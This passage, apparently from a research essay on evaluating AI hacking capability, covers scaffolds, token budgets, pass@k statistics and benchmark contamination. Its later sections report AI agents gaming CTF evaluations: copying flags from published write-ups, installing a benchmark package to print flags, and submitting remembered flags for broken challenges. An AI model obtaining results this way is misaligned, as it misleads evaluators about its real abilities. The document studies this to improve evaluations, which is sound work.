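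Holding the scaffold fixed can also hide what models can do with better tools. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI measured this on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. It compared the strongest model at each date in a basic ReAct scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold outside developers had built by then. The gap was widest in late 2024, when better scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model in the basic scaffold did not match the best agent from the previous generation. A risk assessor who looked only at the basic scaffold would have rated a new model as less capable than agents people had already built with an older one.

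The two lines have since begun to converge. AISI doesn't know whether this is because scaffolds now matter less, because the benchmark is close to saturation, or because developers need time to build scaffolds for new models. Whatever the cause, the basic-scaffold line must have risen faster than the best-agent line. So tracking models with a reference scaffold can overstate how fast the best available agents are improving, even though it understates how good they are.

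The token cap probably has the opposite effect on the slope. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed cap limits them more. Forecasters can't assume a reference-scaffold trend is a lower or an upper bound on the rate of progress.

Trend data should also record each model's checkpoint, or version, because checkpoints with the same model name may differ in capability. After its first report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint. The earlier checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one in 6 of 10. That difference could be luck, but the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time.

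### Reruns, equal tuning and open contests

Testers can adopt a better scaffold without losing the trend by rerunning older models in it. Statisticians similarly link two price indices when the basket of goods changes. Suppose a 2024 model scores 30% in the old scaffold and a 2025 model scores 45%. In the new scaffold, the 2025 model scores 60% and a 2026 model scores 80%. The published scores rise by 50 points, but 15 of those come from moving the 2025 model to the new scaffold. The linked model trend is the other 35 points, 15 measured in the old scaffold and 20 in the new one.

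The result depends on which model links the old and new scaffolds, because another model might have gained 5 or 30 points from the same change. Rerunning several old models on the new scaffold shows how much the gain varies between models, and which ones fit it too poorly to be good links.

An older model is also a useful control for individual findings. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe vulnerabilities found in the evaluation. Irregular concluded that these findings reflected an ability the previous generation already had. Without the GPT-5.5 results, readers might have mistaken it for a new ability.

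The main obstacle to reruns is that developers retire old models, as OpenAI did with o1-preview. Open-weight models avoid this because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them. AISI includes such models in its cyber tests, and in 2025 it found that they lagged the frontier by 6 to 10 months. A tester who kept a few open-weight models from each year could run them on every later scaffold, making results from different scaffolds easier to compare.

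Equal tuning means finding the best scaffold for each model instead of using a common one. This removes the bias towards models that happen to suit the reference scaffold. Irregular does something similar on FrontierCyber, its set of challenges based on real systems in current use. It reports each model's success rate in whichever scaffold performed best.

Taking the best of several scores also biases the result upward. Suppose a tester runs a model once in each of four equally good scaffolds on 40 challenges. Run-to-run variation can give each score a standard error of up to 8 points, and the highest of the four scores will be about one standard error too high on average. A model tested in four scaffolds would therefore seem up to 8 points better than an equally capable model tested in one. Testers can avoid this by using one set of challenges to choose the scaffold and another to measure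 the score they report.

"Equal effort" is also hard to define. Ten hours of an engineer's time achieve more in 2026 than in 2024, because the engineer can start from what people have learned since. For a fair comparison, someone would have to tune a scaffold for the 2024 model using the newer techniques. Equal tuning over several years therefore requires access to old models, as reruns do, and takes far more work.

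Contests bring in more people with different ideas. Palisade ran two hacking tournaments in 2025 in which outside teams entered AI agents of their own design. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that one team spent about 500 hours building its system and another spent 17 hours on prompts for existing agents. In the first tournament, four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and most agents beat most of the roughly 150 human teams. The second tournament had nearly 18,000 human players, and the best of the four agents solved 20 of the 62 challenges.

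The tournaments showed roughly what many motivated engineers could get out of the models of the time. Palisade's researchers argue that ordinary evaluations leave an "evals gap" between measured and real ability, and that contests should supplement them. In the second tournament, the agents had a 50% chance of solving challenges that took top human teams about 78 minutes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the 50% horizon at over an hour by mid-2025. The figures are similar, but top teams work faster than a typical expert, so the contest result is probably more impressive.

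Contests have serious weaknesses as a way to track models, though, because teams choose their own models and put in very different amounts of work, and each event has new challenges. Many challenges in the second tournament required a connection to an outside machine, which most of the agents weren't designed for, so the low solve count partly reflects what the engineers had prepared for. An organiser could fix some of this by assigning every team the same two models, one current and one a year old, and scoring each model separately.

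Reruns give the most information about a model trend for the effort, since they need only a few extra runs each time the scaffold changes. Contests are more useful to a risk assessor, who wants to know how far a determined outsider could get.

### Tracking the model or the whole system

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in a governance paper, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, that offensive capability belongs to the model, scaffold and evaluation protocol together. On this view, a trend for models alone measures the wrong thing, and a government that wants to know how dangerous AI hacking has become should test complete systems.

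The paper's main experiment on this point used a very small 1.2-billion-parameter model and a C program of about 550 lines with nine planted vulnerabilities. Several copies of the model worked inside a pipeline that also searched the code for suspicious patterns, fed the program hand-written attack inputs and detected memory errors with AddressSanitizer. The pipeline found all nine vulnerabilities. Without the pattern search, the hand-written inputs and a step that corrected the model's labels, the model identified two of the nine vulnerable lines and could not trigger any of the bugs.

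Riegler and colleagues also cite work on a stronger model, whose pass rate on an 89-task benchmark ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. They add an example from June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two models. Anthropic understood the reason for the order to be a jailbreak that consisted mainly of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. It replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The dispute was about how much the model, the prompt and the task had each contributed, and there was no agreed way to measure that.

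The small-model experiment also supports tracking models separately. According to Riegler and colleagues' own breakdown, the model was credited with only one find, which another part of the pipeline had already made. Conventional security tools produced nearly all the results. A trend line for complete systems would include that success as AI capability, and it could keep rising as engineers added better conventional tools around a model that never improved.

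Models also deserve separate attention because a better one can be used in many existing scaffolds, and because governments and developers can restrict access to a model more easily than to a published scaffold. Riegler and colleagues partly agree, writing that the strongest argument for restricting access to a model is that it is hard to predict what outsiders will get from it. They consider model-level testing necessary but insufficient. They do not claim that systems matter more than models, because they never varied the size of the model in the pipeline.

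In AISI's time-horizon evaluations, Mythos Preview solved tasks that take experts more than eight hours, using a simple scaffold with a tight token cap. Elaborate scaffolding may be essential for a 1.2-billion-parameter model but much less important at the frontier, which is a reason not to generalise from either case.

Forecasters and risk assessors need different measures, so it makes sense to publish both, as AISI did for SWE-bench, with one line for a reference scaffold and another for the best system known at each date. Riegler and colleagues would also have developers present their own capability results as a lower bound and disclose how they elicited them.

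## Accounting for attempts, turns and tokens

A tester can raise a score without changing the model or the scaffold by allowing more attempts, turns or tokens. This takes money, but no training and little engineering. According to *CT0*, a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". A trend measured in the same scaffold can therefore rise because testers increased the budget, and a trend measured with a low fixed budget can miss progress that appears only in long runs.

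How much a larger budget helps depends on the model and the scaffold. A hundred extra turns help little if the scaffold shows the model only its last few commands or if the model is stuck in a loop. So a tester who wants to separate the effects of budget, model and scaffold has to vary the budget while keeping the other two fixed.

### Attempts

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to run each challenge five times and see whether any run succeeds. This gives a noisy answer, because each challenge counts as simply solved or unsolved. It is better to run each challenge $n$ times, with $n$ larger than $k$, and count the successes $c$. The standard estimator, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021 for testing models that write code, is then

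$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ runs out of $n$, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick $k$ runs that all failed. The result is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain at least one success.

An agent that solves a challenge in 3 of 12 runs has a pass@1 of $1 - 9/12$, or 25%. Of the 792 possible sets of five runs, 126 contain only failures, so its pass@5 is $1 - 126/792$, or 84%.

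A common shortcut, $1 - (1 - 0.25)^5$, gives 76%. This method gives results that are too low on average because it treats the agent's estimated success rate of 25% as the true rate. The estimator is correct on average if the runs are independent, but 12 runs are few. The estimate would be 68% with one fewer success and 93% with one more.

Pass@k has to be calculated for each challenge separately and then averaged. An agent that always solves the same half of the challenges and an agent that solves every challenge half the time both score 50% with one attempt, but their pass@5 scores are 50% and 97%. Converting a published single-attempt score into a five-attempt score therefore requires the results for each challenge.

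Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by several governments' AI institutes on two open-source models, called Model E and Model F. The testers ran each model ten times on each of 79 InterCode-CTF tasks. Model E solved 39 of the tasks in some runs but not others, and Model F did the same on 45. Model E failed each of those 39 tasks between one and nine times, so its pass@10 must have been between 5 and 44 percentage points above its pass@1.

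Extra attempts also multiply the token budget. Five attempts capped at 2 million tokens each can use as many tokens as one attempt capped at 10 million, so those are the two set-ups to compare. Suppose the three successes in the example came after 1 million, 1.5 million and 8 million tokens.

| Cap per attempt | Successes in 12 runs | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 2 | 17% | 68% |
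| 10 million tokens | 3 | 25% | 84% |

Five short attempts do much better here than one long attempt (68% versus 25%). If all three successes had needed 8 million tokens, none of the short attempts would have succeeded.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) measured this trade-off on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The closest to a CTF is TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks on a command line. Splitting 10 million tokens into ten separate runs, rather than using them in one, raised the average TerminalBench score from 65.7% to 72.0%. Below a total of about 5 million tokens, one long run scored higher. Newer models gained less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower with split runs. If CTFs behave the same way, a trend scored by pass@10 will look flatter than one that gives each model the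 same total number of tokens in a single run.

### Budgets of 50 million tokens

Token budgets usually count what the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads its history on every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history, 100 turns use about 5 million tokens in total. Even a cap of 2.5 million tokens would end the run after about 70 turns, possibly while the agent is still exploring.

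AISI and Irregular tested how much such caps matter, using private cyber tasks and frontier models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used scaffolds that compressed older history so runs could continue beyond the model's context window. Before this, testers mostly assumed that extra budget would change little, because earlier models tended to lose track of their progress or fail to recover from mistakes.

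AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens allowed, $T$:

$$S(T) \approx a + b \log_2 T$$

Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, $b$. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. The first doubling adds 2 million tokens per attempt, while the last, from 25 to 50 million, adds 25 million. The relation cannot hold indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100%.

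Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million, four times the cap in AISI's time-horizon trend, would have concluded that the models couldn't solve these tasks. The long runs cost AISI only about $10 each on average and never more than $60, though ten runs on each of 50 tasks would still cost about $5,000 per model.

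The newer models gained more from the extra budget and could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. AISI and Irregular write that they "cannot precisely quantify the relative contributions of scaffold design and model capability" to these gains. Many long runs would have been impossible if the scaffold had not compressed the history, so some of the gain credited to tokens belongs to the scaffold. The comparison between older and newer models is firmer because both had the same type of scaffold. It suggests that the ability to benefit from a long run is partly a property of the model.

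McFadyen and colleagues report a longer series, covering ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 CTF tasks. Each model had five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten models' performance was still improving at the cap. The data come from AISI's earlier evaluations, so the series isn't an independent replication.

"Still improving" is also a low bar here. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the cap $B$ from the gain $y(B) - y(B/2)$ over the last doubling:

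$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

They treat a curve as levelling off if $g$ is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 71 tasks and five runs each, a single run is worth 0.28 points, so two late successes out of 355 runs would be enough to class a model as still improving. The finding shows that none of the ten curves was completely flat, but some may have been close to it.

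### How a low cap distorts a trend

The table uses invented numbers to show how much a low cap can flatten a trend. The older model gains 2 points per doubling of the budget and the newer one gains 6.

| Budget | Older model | Newer model | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 20% | 26% | 6 points |
| 50 million tokens | 29% | 54% | 25 points |

A cap of 2 million tokens lowers the older model's score by 9 points and the newer model's by 28. A forecaster who used that cap throughout would see a nearly flat trend, although the newer model is much more capable. Under-elicitation caused by a limited budget can therefore affect new scores more than old ones, even though it is often described as a problem with old scores.

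A token cap can also have the opposite effect. In the 71-task CTF data, newer models solved more tasks, solved them more reliably, and needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve. Suppose an older model needs 3 million tokens for a challenge and a newer one needs 1 million. Only the newer model solves it under a cap of 2 million, but both solve it under a cap of 5 million. A low cap probably flattens the trend on hard tasks, where newer models' extra solves come late, and may steepen it on tasks that both generations can solve. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations at matched budgets across a wide range rather than at a single budget.

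AISI's tests on simulated networks allow a rough comparison between the gains from newer models and those from larger token budgets. In a 32-step attack with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose nearly sixfold in eighteen months, from 1.7 for GPT-4o (released in August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). Raising the budget tenfold, to 100 million tokens, improved performance by up to 59%. Neither figure comes from CTFs, but they make it hard to argue that bigger budgets explain most of the recent progress in AI hacking.

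### Lyptus Research's 10-million-token rerun

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, found a much larger budget effect in 2026. It used METR's method to estimate time horizons from 291 tasks. Its benchmarks included InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, as well as tests that are not CTFs (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task. The horizon rose to 10.5 hours with 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

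Lyptus estimates that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the 3.4-fold increase from a larger budget equals about ten months of progress from new models. A laboratory that raised its budget from 2 to 10 million tokens between two points on a trend line could have reported that much progress without testing a new model.

Some of the increase may come from a second attempt rather than the extra tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned online summary of the study, describes the test as a rerun of the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If that is right, the model kept its successes from the first round and got another chance at everything else. On a task it solves half the time, a second attempt alone would raise its success rate to 75%.

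Under the time-horizon formula, a second attempt at the original 2 million tokens could have raised the horizon from 3.1 to about 7.5 hours if $\beta$, the steepness of the curve, is 1. With two independent attempts, the model has an even chance of at least one success on tasks that it solves 29% of the time in a single attempt. At that $\beta$, those tasks are 2.4 times as long as the ones it solves half the time. The effect would be smaller if $\beta$ is higher or if some failures would recur in every attempt. Rerunning the same failures with 2 million tokens as well would show how much of the gain came from the extra tokens.

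The Decoder also reports that the researchers think they are still underestimating the rate of progress. A higher horizon for one recent model isn't enough to show this, because older models might have gained just as much from 10 million tokens. However, AISI and Irregular's comparison of older and newer models makes it likely that the older ones would have gained less.

### When more tokens did not help

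The international joint test published in January 2026 suggests the opposite. AISI also took part in this test, along with the EU AI Office and Australia, so different views on how to run an agent are unlikely to explain the conflicting results. The testers gave Models E and F a standard limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and ten attempts at each Cybench challenge, then doubled the token limit for Model E.

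Doubling Model E's token limit barely improved its Cybench success rate of around 10%, even though the model had used up all its tokens in about 81% of its failed runs. Seah and colleagues also calculated what both models would have scored under lower limits, and found that returns had diminished before 1 million tokens on both Cybench and InterCode-CTF.

The narrower range of budgets explains only part of the contrast with AISI and Irregular's results. Under a logarithmic relation, doubling the budget once should raise the score only slightly. But at the 5.4 points per doubling in AISI's illustration, Model E would have gained about 5 points, and 400 runs at each limit should have been enough to detect that gain.

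Cybench isn't the explanation either, because other models do gain from larger budgets on it. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 percentage points more of the benchmark with a maximum budget of $2.10 per run than with one of $0.80.

Judging by the transcripts, Model E seems to have wasted its extra tokens. In 29% of its runs it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row, and in 55% its written reasoning barely changed from one step to the next. The corresponding figures for Model F were 12% and 4%. Model F tended to stop early and reached the token limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench runs, so a higher limit could have helped it only in those runs.

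This matches AISI and Irregular's description of earlier models, so the most likely explanation is that Models E and F lacked recent frontier models' ability to use long runs. The scaffold may also have contributed. AISI and Irregular's set-up compressed old history, but the joint test's list of standard settings does not mention this. In one example of stalled reasoning, Model E tried to give up, but the run did not end, and it repeated the same intention on the next turn. That looks like a failure in how the model and scaffold worked together, which more tokens could not fix.

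Model E's record also shows why testers shouldn't infer under-elicitation from the share of runs that hit the cap. A run that hits the cap might have been one command away from the flag, or it might have made no progress for a million tokens.

### Choosing a budget

The best evidence about a budget comes from running well past it. A tester can give each model a generous cap and several attempts per challenge, and record how many tokens, turns and dollars each run had used when it captured the flag. These records are enough to calculate the score at any lower cap without running the model again. If run $i$ first captured the flag after using $\kappa_i$ tokens, the success rate at cap $B$ is the share of all $N$ runs that had succeeded by then:

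$$S(B) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le B)$$

Runs that never captured the flag count as zero. Kassianik and colleagues applied this kind of replay to 39 Cybench challenges, with three runs of each. They used one scaffold for all models and measured the budget in dollars.

| Model | Replayed at $0.80 | Full budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 points |
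| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0 points |

GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is 36 points at the lower cap and 20 points at the higher one, so changing the cap alone can nearly halve the apparent gap between two models. The DeepSeek v4 Pro result needs more caution because Kassianik and colleagues had capped its original runs at $0.75, while the other three models could spend $2.10. Replaying a run under a lower cap can't show what the model would have done with a larger budget.

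Replay also assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower cap. That is reasonable here because the agents did not know their budgets. An agent that sees a countdown may hurry or submit a guess near the end, and one that plans at a fixed turn, like Palisade's, may need a different schedule. Testers should check such agents with a few real runs at the lower cap.

The next step is to plot cost per success, a measure Irregular proposed that divides the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. It is high at a very low cap because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the cap rises, then climbs again when most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in their own data and suggest using the low point to estimate capability without overspending.

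The budget cap with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what an attacker would find economical, but the model's success rate can keep rising well above that cap. At a cap of $0.80, DeepSeek v4 Flash's runs cost $30.43 in total and about 89 of 117 succeeded, or $0.34 per success. At $2.10, they cost $48.88 and about 101 succeeded, or $0.48 per success. The 12 additional successes cost about $1.54 each. Testing only at the $0.80 cap would miss the 10-point gain in success rate, which matters when assessing the risk from attackers who care more about getting in than about the price.

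Published cost-per-solve figures need checking before anyone compares them. Kassianik and colleagues report $1.03 and $1.45 for the same two cases, three times as much. They appear to divide the cost of all three runs by the average number of challenges solved in a single run. If their totals covered only one run per challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 would have averaged $2.43 per run, above the cap.

The unit of the budget should suit the purpose of the test. Under the same $2.10 cap, DeepSeek v4 Flash made an average of 145 tool calls per run and Claude Opus 4.8 made 24, partly because DeepSeek's tokens are cheaper. Results under a dollar cap therefore depend on price as well as ability. A dollar cap suits a risk assessor who wants to know what an attacker can afford, but a forecaster should prefer a token cap. Turns are harder to interpret, since a turn may contain one short command or a long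 script. A tester who records dollars, tokens and turns can plot the results in whichever unit a reader needs.

Reporting the whole curve lets a forecaster compare two models at the same budget, a risk assessor look at the highest budget, and readers see whether the ranking depends on the cap. In practice, sources often omit even the cap. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on their five non-cyber benchmarks and found that 69% gave no token budget and 93% gave no turn limit.

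The last step is to show that the curve has levelled off. The slope over the final doubling is a useful measure, but the tester should also report how many runs it rests on, given how few late successes can change the verdict. The failures need checking as well, because something other than ability can flatten a curve:

- A time limit can end runs before they reach the token cap. On *CryptanalysisBench*, a set of code-breaking tasks, Anthropic's Mythos 5 solved 42 of the 49 first-tier tasks in two hours each and 47 in sixteen. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) attributes the gains to time for building and running attacks, and not to new cryptanalytic ability.
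- Refusals end a run almost immediately. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of 117 Cybench runs and scored 9.4%. In a later set of runs, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account, it scored 87.2%.
- Loops use up tokens without any progress, as they did for Model E. A different scaffold might break them, so the plateau belongs to that pairing of model and scaffold.

If the curve is still rising at the highest token budget the tester can run, the score is a lower bound, and the report should give it as "at least 60% at 50 million tokens" instead of "60%". Extending the curve by eye is risky, because a logarithmic trend can stop at any point. To compare model generations, the tester should also run the older models at the same high cap, even if they seem to have levelled off much earlier. The size of their late gains shows whether a lower cap would have distorted the trend.

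## Checking whether a captured flag was earned

A longer run gives an agent more time to solve a challenge, but also more time to get the flag some other way, and the checking program accepts the flag in either case. The model may have memorised the flag or the challenge's solution during training, which is contamination. An agent with internet access may find a write-up, the solution that organisers or competitors publish after a contest. The testers may have left the flag in a file that the agent can read, or the agent may guess it. In all these cases, the score rises without any improvement in the model's hacking ability or the elicitation.

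Unearned flags also get counted as model or scaffold progress. Suppose a 2024 model solves 40 of 100 challenges. A 2026 model has no more skill, but its training data included write-ups for 15 of the other 60, so it scores 55% in the same scaffold. A fixed-scaffold trend would count those 15 points as model progress. If the 2024 model instead gets a search tool that finds the same 15 write-ups, it also scores 55%, and a fixed-model experiment would count the 15 points as scaffold progress. A crossed design would repeat both mistakes because it uses the same scores.

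### Flags from memory

Turtayev and colleagues worried about contamination because their scores were far above earlier ones and an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes made up flags for unrelated tasks when it got stuck. To check, they told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks and gave it 12 turns per task. It submitted nine correct flags, seven of them within one or two turns.

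A model that produces a flag on its first turn may have memorised it, but Turtayev and colleagues took the seven quick answers as a sign that those tasks were easy. They don't report removing the task files or the command line, so the agent may have solved some tasks despite the instruction. The test could also have missed flags that a model recalls only after seeing a challenge's files. It did not explain the log that had made the team most suspicious, in which the agent used a web address from a different challenge. The team concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark.

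Nine memorised flags would barely change the headline score, though. Without those tasks, Palisade's final agent would still have solved at least 72 of 76, or 95%.

A cleaner test gives the model only the challenge description. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Reveree* on reverse-engineering challenges, in which the solver works out what a compiled program does. Models reproduced some picoCTF flags but showed almost no recall of flags from NYU CTF Bench. InterCode-CTF draws on picoCTF, so it is more exposed to memorization than NYU CTF Bench. When the team reran agents on renamed or reworded challenges, the agents still solved most of the ones they had solved before.

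*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) took the rewriting further, using a program to generate altered versions of 14 InterCode-CTF and two Cybench challenges that leading models could already solve. Each challenge's original attack still worked on its altered versions. Renaming everything in the code and adding irrelevant comments left the average score at 96.1%. Renaming combined with four kinds of inserted clutter lowered it to 55.7%, and a tool that disguises code lowered it to 28.4%.

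The 96.1% score suggests that the models weren't just matching familiar text. The two lower scores don't show that earlier solves came from memory, since disguised code is harder for any solver to read. Rewriting the code can't rule out contamination either, because a model that had memorised the method from a write-up could still apply it after every variable was renamed.

*AICrypto* (2025), a test of cryptography skills, offers some evidence that memorised solutions don't have a large effect on scores. It compares 85 CTF challenges that have official solutions online with 65 that don't. Models did no better on the challenges with online solutions and tended to do worse. The two groups may differ in difficulty, but if models had memorised many of the solutions, we would expect them to do at least somewhat better on those challenges.

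Logs can give more direct evidence about a single solve. *EnIGMA* presents ways to quantify leaked solutions and reports a behavior noticed during that work, called soliloquizing, in which the model invents command outputs. If an invented output contains the correct flag, the model must have remembered it, guessed it or worked it out earlier. The log may still look like a successful attack, so a reviewer needs the scaffold's own record of which commands ran.

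### Reused challenges and live ones

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered agents in five live competitions in July and August 2025 because models can't have memorised unreleased challenges. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in the EnIGMA and D-CIPHER scaffolds, with three attempts per challenge at about $3 each. On average, these six agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges and, under the same limits, 14.4% of 180 NYU CTF Bench challenges from 2017 to 2023.

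The difference might be due to contamination or to the live events being harder. CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, gives each event a weight based on participation, results and votes. The live events had an average weight of 39.6, against 31.6 for the NYU events, so by this rough measure they were somewhat harder. Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

If contamination is inflating a trend, the gap between reused and new challenges should grow with newer models, because contamination should help models with later training data more. A difference in difficulty should affect old and new models in roughly the same way. In the *CTFusion* results, each model's success rate was 2.2 to 2.4 times as high on the reused challenges as on the new ones, and the three models ranked in the same order on both sets. These results show no sign of a growing bias, but the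 comparison is a weak test because all three models have training data from after 2023 and could have seen every NYU challenge.

Lee and colleagues also instructed two of the models, in the D-CIPHER scaffold, not to use prior knowledge of the challenge. Solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They attribute much of this 29% drop to the models no longer recalling solutions. But an instruction can't remove what a model has memorized, and telling it to rely only on its own reasoning may have reduced its use of ordinary security knowledge. The drop is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent.

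### Web search as a scaffold improvement

Lee and colleagues then added a web-search tool to D-CIPHER, and its average score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. On a chart of scaffolds, this would look like one of the larger gains from any single tool.

The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63 of them, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it followed a write-up. One agent installed a Python package published with the benchmark, loaded the challenge by name and printed its flag.

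The percentages correspond to 68 solves without search and 130 with it, out of 540 combinations of model and challenge. The gain was 62 solves, fewer than the 71 cases of cheating, so cheating could account for all of it. Lee and colleagues don't say how many of the 71 cases produced a solve, or how many of those challenges the agent would have solved anyway.

The prompt encouraged this behaviour by requiring every plan to start with a web search. Lee and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that human competitors also begin by looking up techniques. In one challenge, the agent likewise searched for common CTF attack methods, then found the weakness in the program itself. The original D-CIPHER solved the same challenge without searching. A search tool can therefore be a real improvement, but a benchmark with published solutions is poorly suited to measuring it.

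### Tracing each flag to its source

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* introduces CTF-ABACUS, a method that uses a run's log to trace where the flag came from. It finds the first step that attacks the target and the first place the flag appears. A flag counts as exploit-backed only if it came from the target after such a step. The researchers applied the method to 1,435 attempts by six recent models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including InterCode-CTF and Cybench. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each judged the logs. Security researchers then reviewed a sample without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the exploit-backed verdicts and 86.7% of the verdicts that the flag came from the target without a demonstrated exploit.

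The agents recovered 1,056 flags.

| How the agent got the flag | Share of recovered flags |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated exploit | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning, confirmed by a human | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

The exploit-backed share ranged across benchmarks from 62% on Cybench to 87%. These figures understate how many flags the agents earned, because a model that decodes a short message in its reasoning has solved the challenge even if it never ran a command. Counting those cases brings the overall share to about 84%.

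Only 17 of the unsupported recoveries involved memory or an outside source such as web search, while in 151 the environment exposed the flag directly. Testers who worry only about contamination would miss the larger problem, at least in this set-up.

An agent may submit a flag it didn't earn when a challenge is broken. In one InterCode-CTF run, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the file it needed, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. In a Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target and took the flag from the organisers' public write-up. Both challenges were unsolvable as set up, so an honest agent would have failed them.

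Counting only exploit-backed flags lowered the six models' scores by about 17 to 23 percentage points and changed their order. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.60 overall, where 1 would mean no change, and ranged from −0.06 to 0.88 on individual benchmarks. Since the correction was similar for every model, the order changed mostly because the models' scores were close to begin with. A correction of that size wouldn't reverse a rise from 20% to 90%. But all six models are recent, so the study doesn't show whether older models earned a larger or smaller share of their flags.

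### Why two Cybench audits disagree

Hamin and Edelman (2025), writing for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, reported successful cheating in just 0.3% of Cybench logs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found much more. The team, from the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models once each on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. With no rule against cheating, the models captured 210 flags in 506 runs, and 78 of those flags (37.1%) involved cheating.

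Dreadnode's 78 cases are 37.1% of passes, whereas CAISI's figure is a share of all runs. Dreadnode's cases make up 15.4% of all runs, which is still fifty times CAISI's figure.

| | CAISI | Dreadnode |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | All 40 | 23 of medium difficulty |
| Models | GPT-5, o3 and others of 2025 or earlier | 22, nearly all newer than GPT-5 |
| Internet access | Through Bash and Python | Also through dedicated search and page-fetching tools |
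| What counts | A correct flag obtained by cheating | A correct flag in any run with a cheating attempt |
| Cases | 4 | 78 |

The last difference between the methods inflates Dreadnode's figure. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search for a write-up as cheating, so an agent that found nothing and then solved the challenge honestly still had a "cheated pass". CAISI used a stricter process, described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Several AI reviewers read each log alongside the reference solution and rated their confidence, and people then checked the successful cases. CAISI calls its figure a lower bound because the reviewers may have missed some cheating.

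Fruitless searches probably don't explain most of the gap. On five of Dreadnode's challenges, when no rule prohibited cheating, no model captured the flag without it. Those five account for 40 of the 78 cases, which suggests that the searches often worked.

Differences in web access and in the models tested probably matter more. Of the 167 Dreadnode runs with a cheating attempt, 161 involved the web. Dreadnode's agents had a search tool, while CAISI's had to write their own commands to fetch pages. CAISI found only two models that succeeded in cheating this way, GPT-5 three times and the older o3 once. Dreadnode's models were mostly newer than GPT-5 and probably better at finding information online.

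Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that other evaluators' rules may already have prevented some cheating. That can't explain much of the difference here, because CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its earlier Cybench prompt didn't tell models not to look up flags or walkthroughs. Nobody has applied both audit methods to the same logs, so it is unknown how much each factor contributes.

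### A cheated pass is not a failed challenge

Dreadnode repeated the test with two different warnings, standard and severe. In the standard warning, it told models to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. In the severe warning, it listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. One model's results under the standard warning were unusable, so that row covers 483 runs.

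| Warning | Runs | All passes | Passes without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 506 | 210 (41.5%) | 132 (26.1%) |
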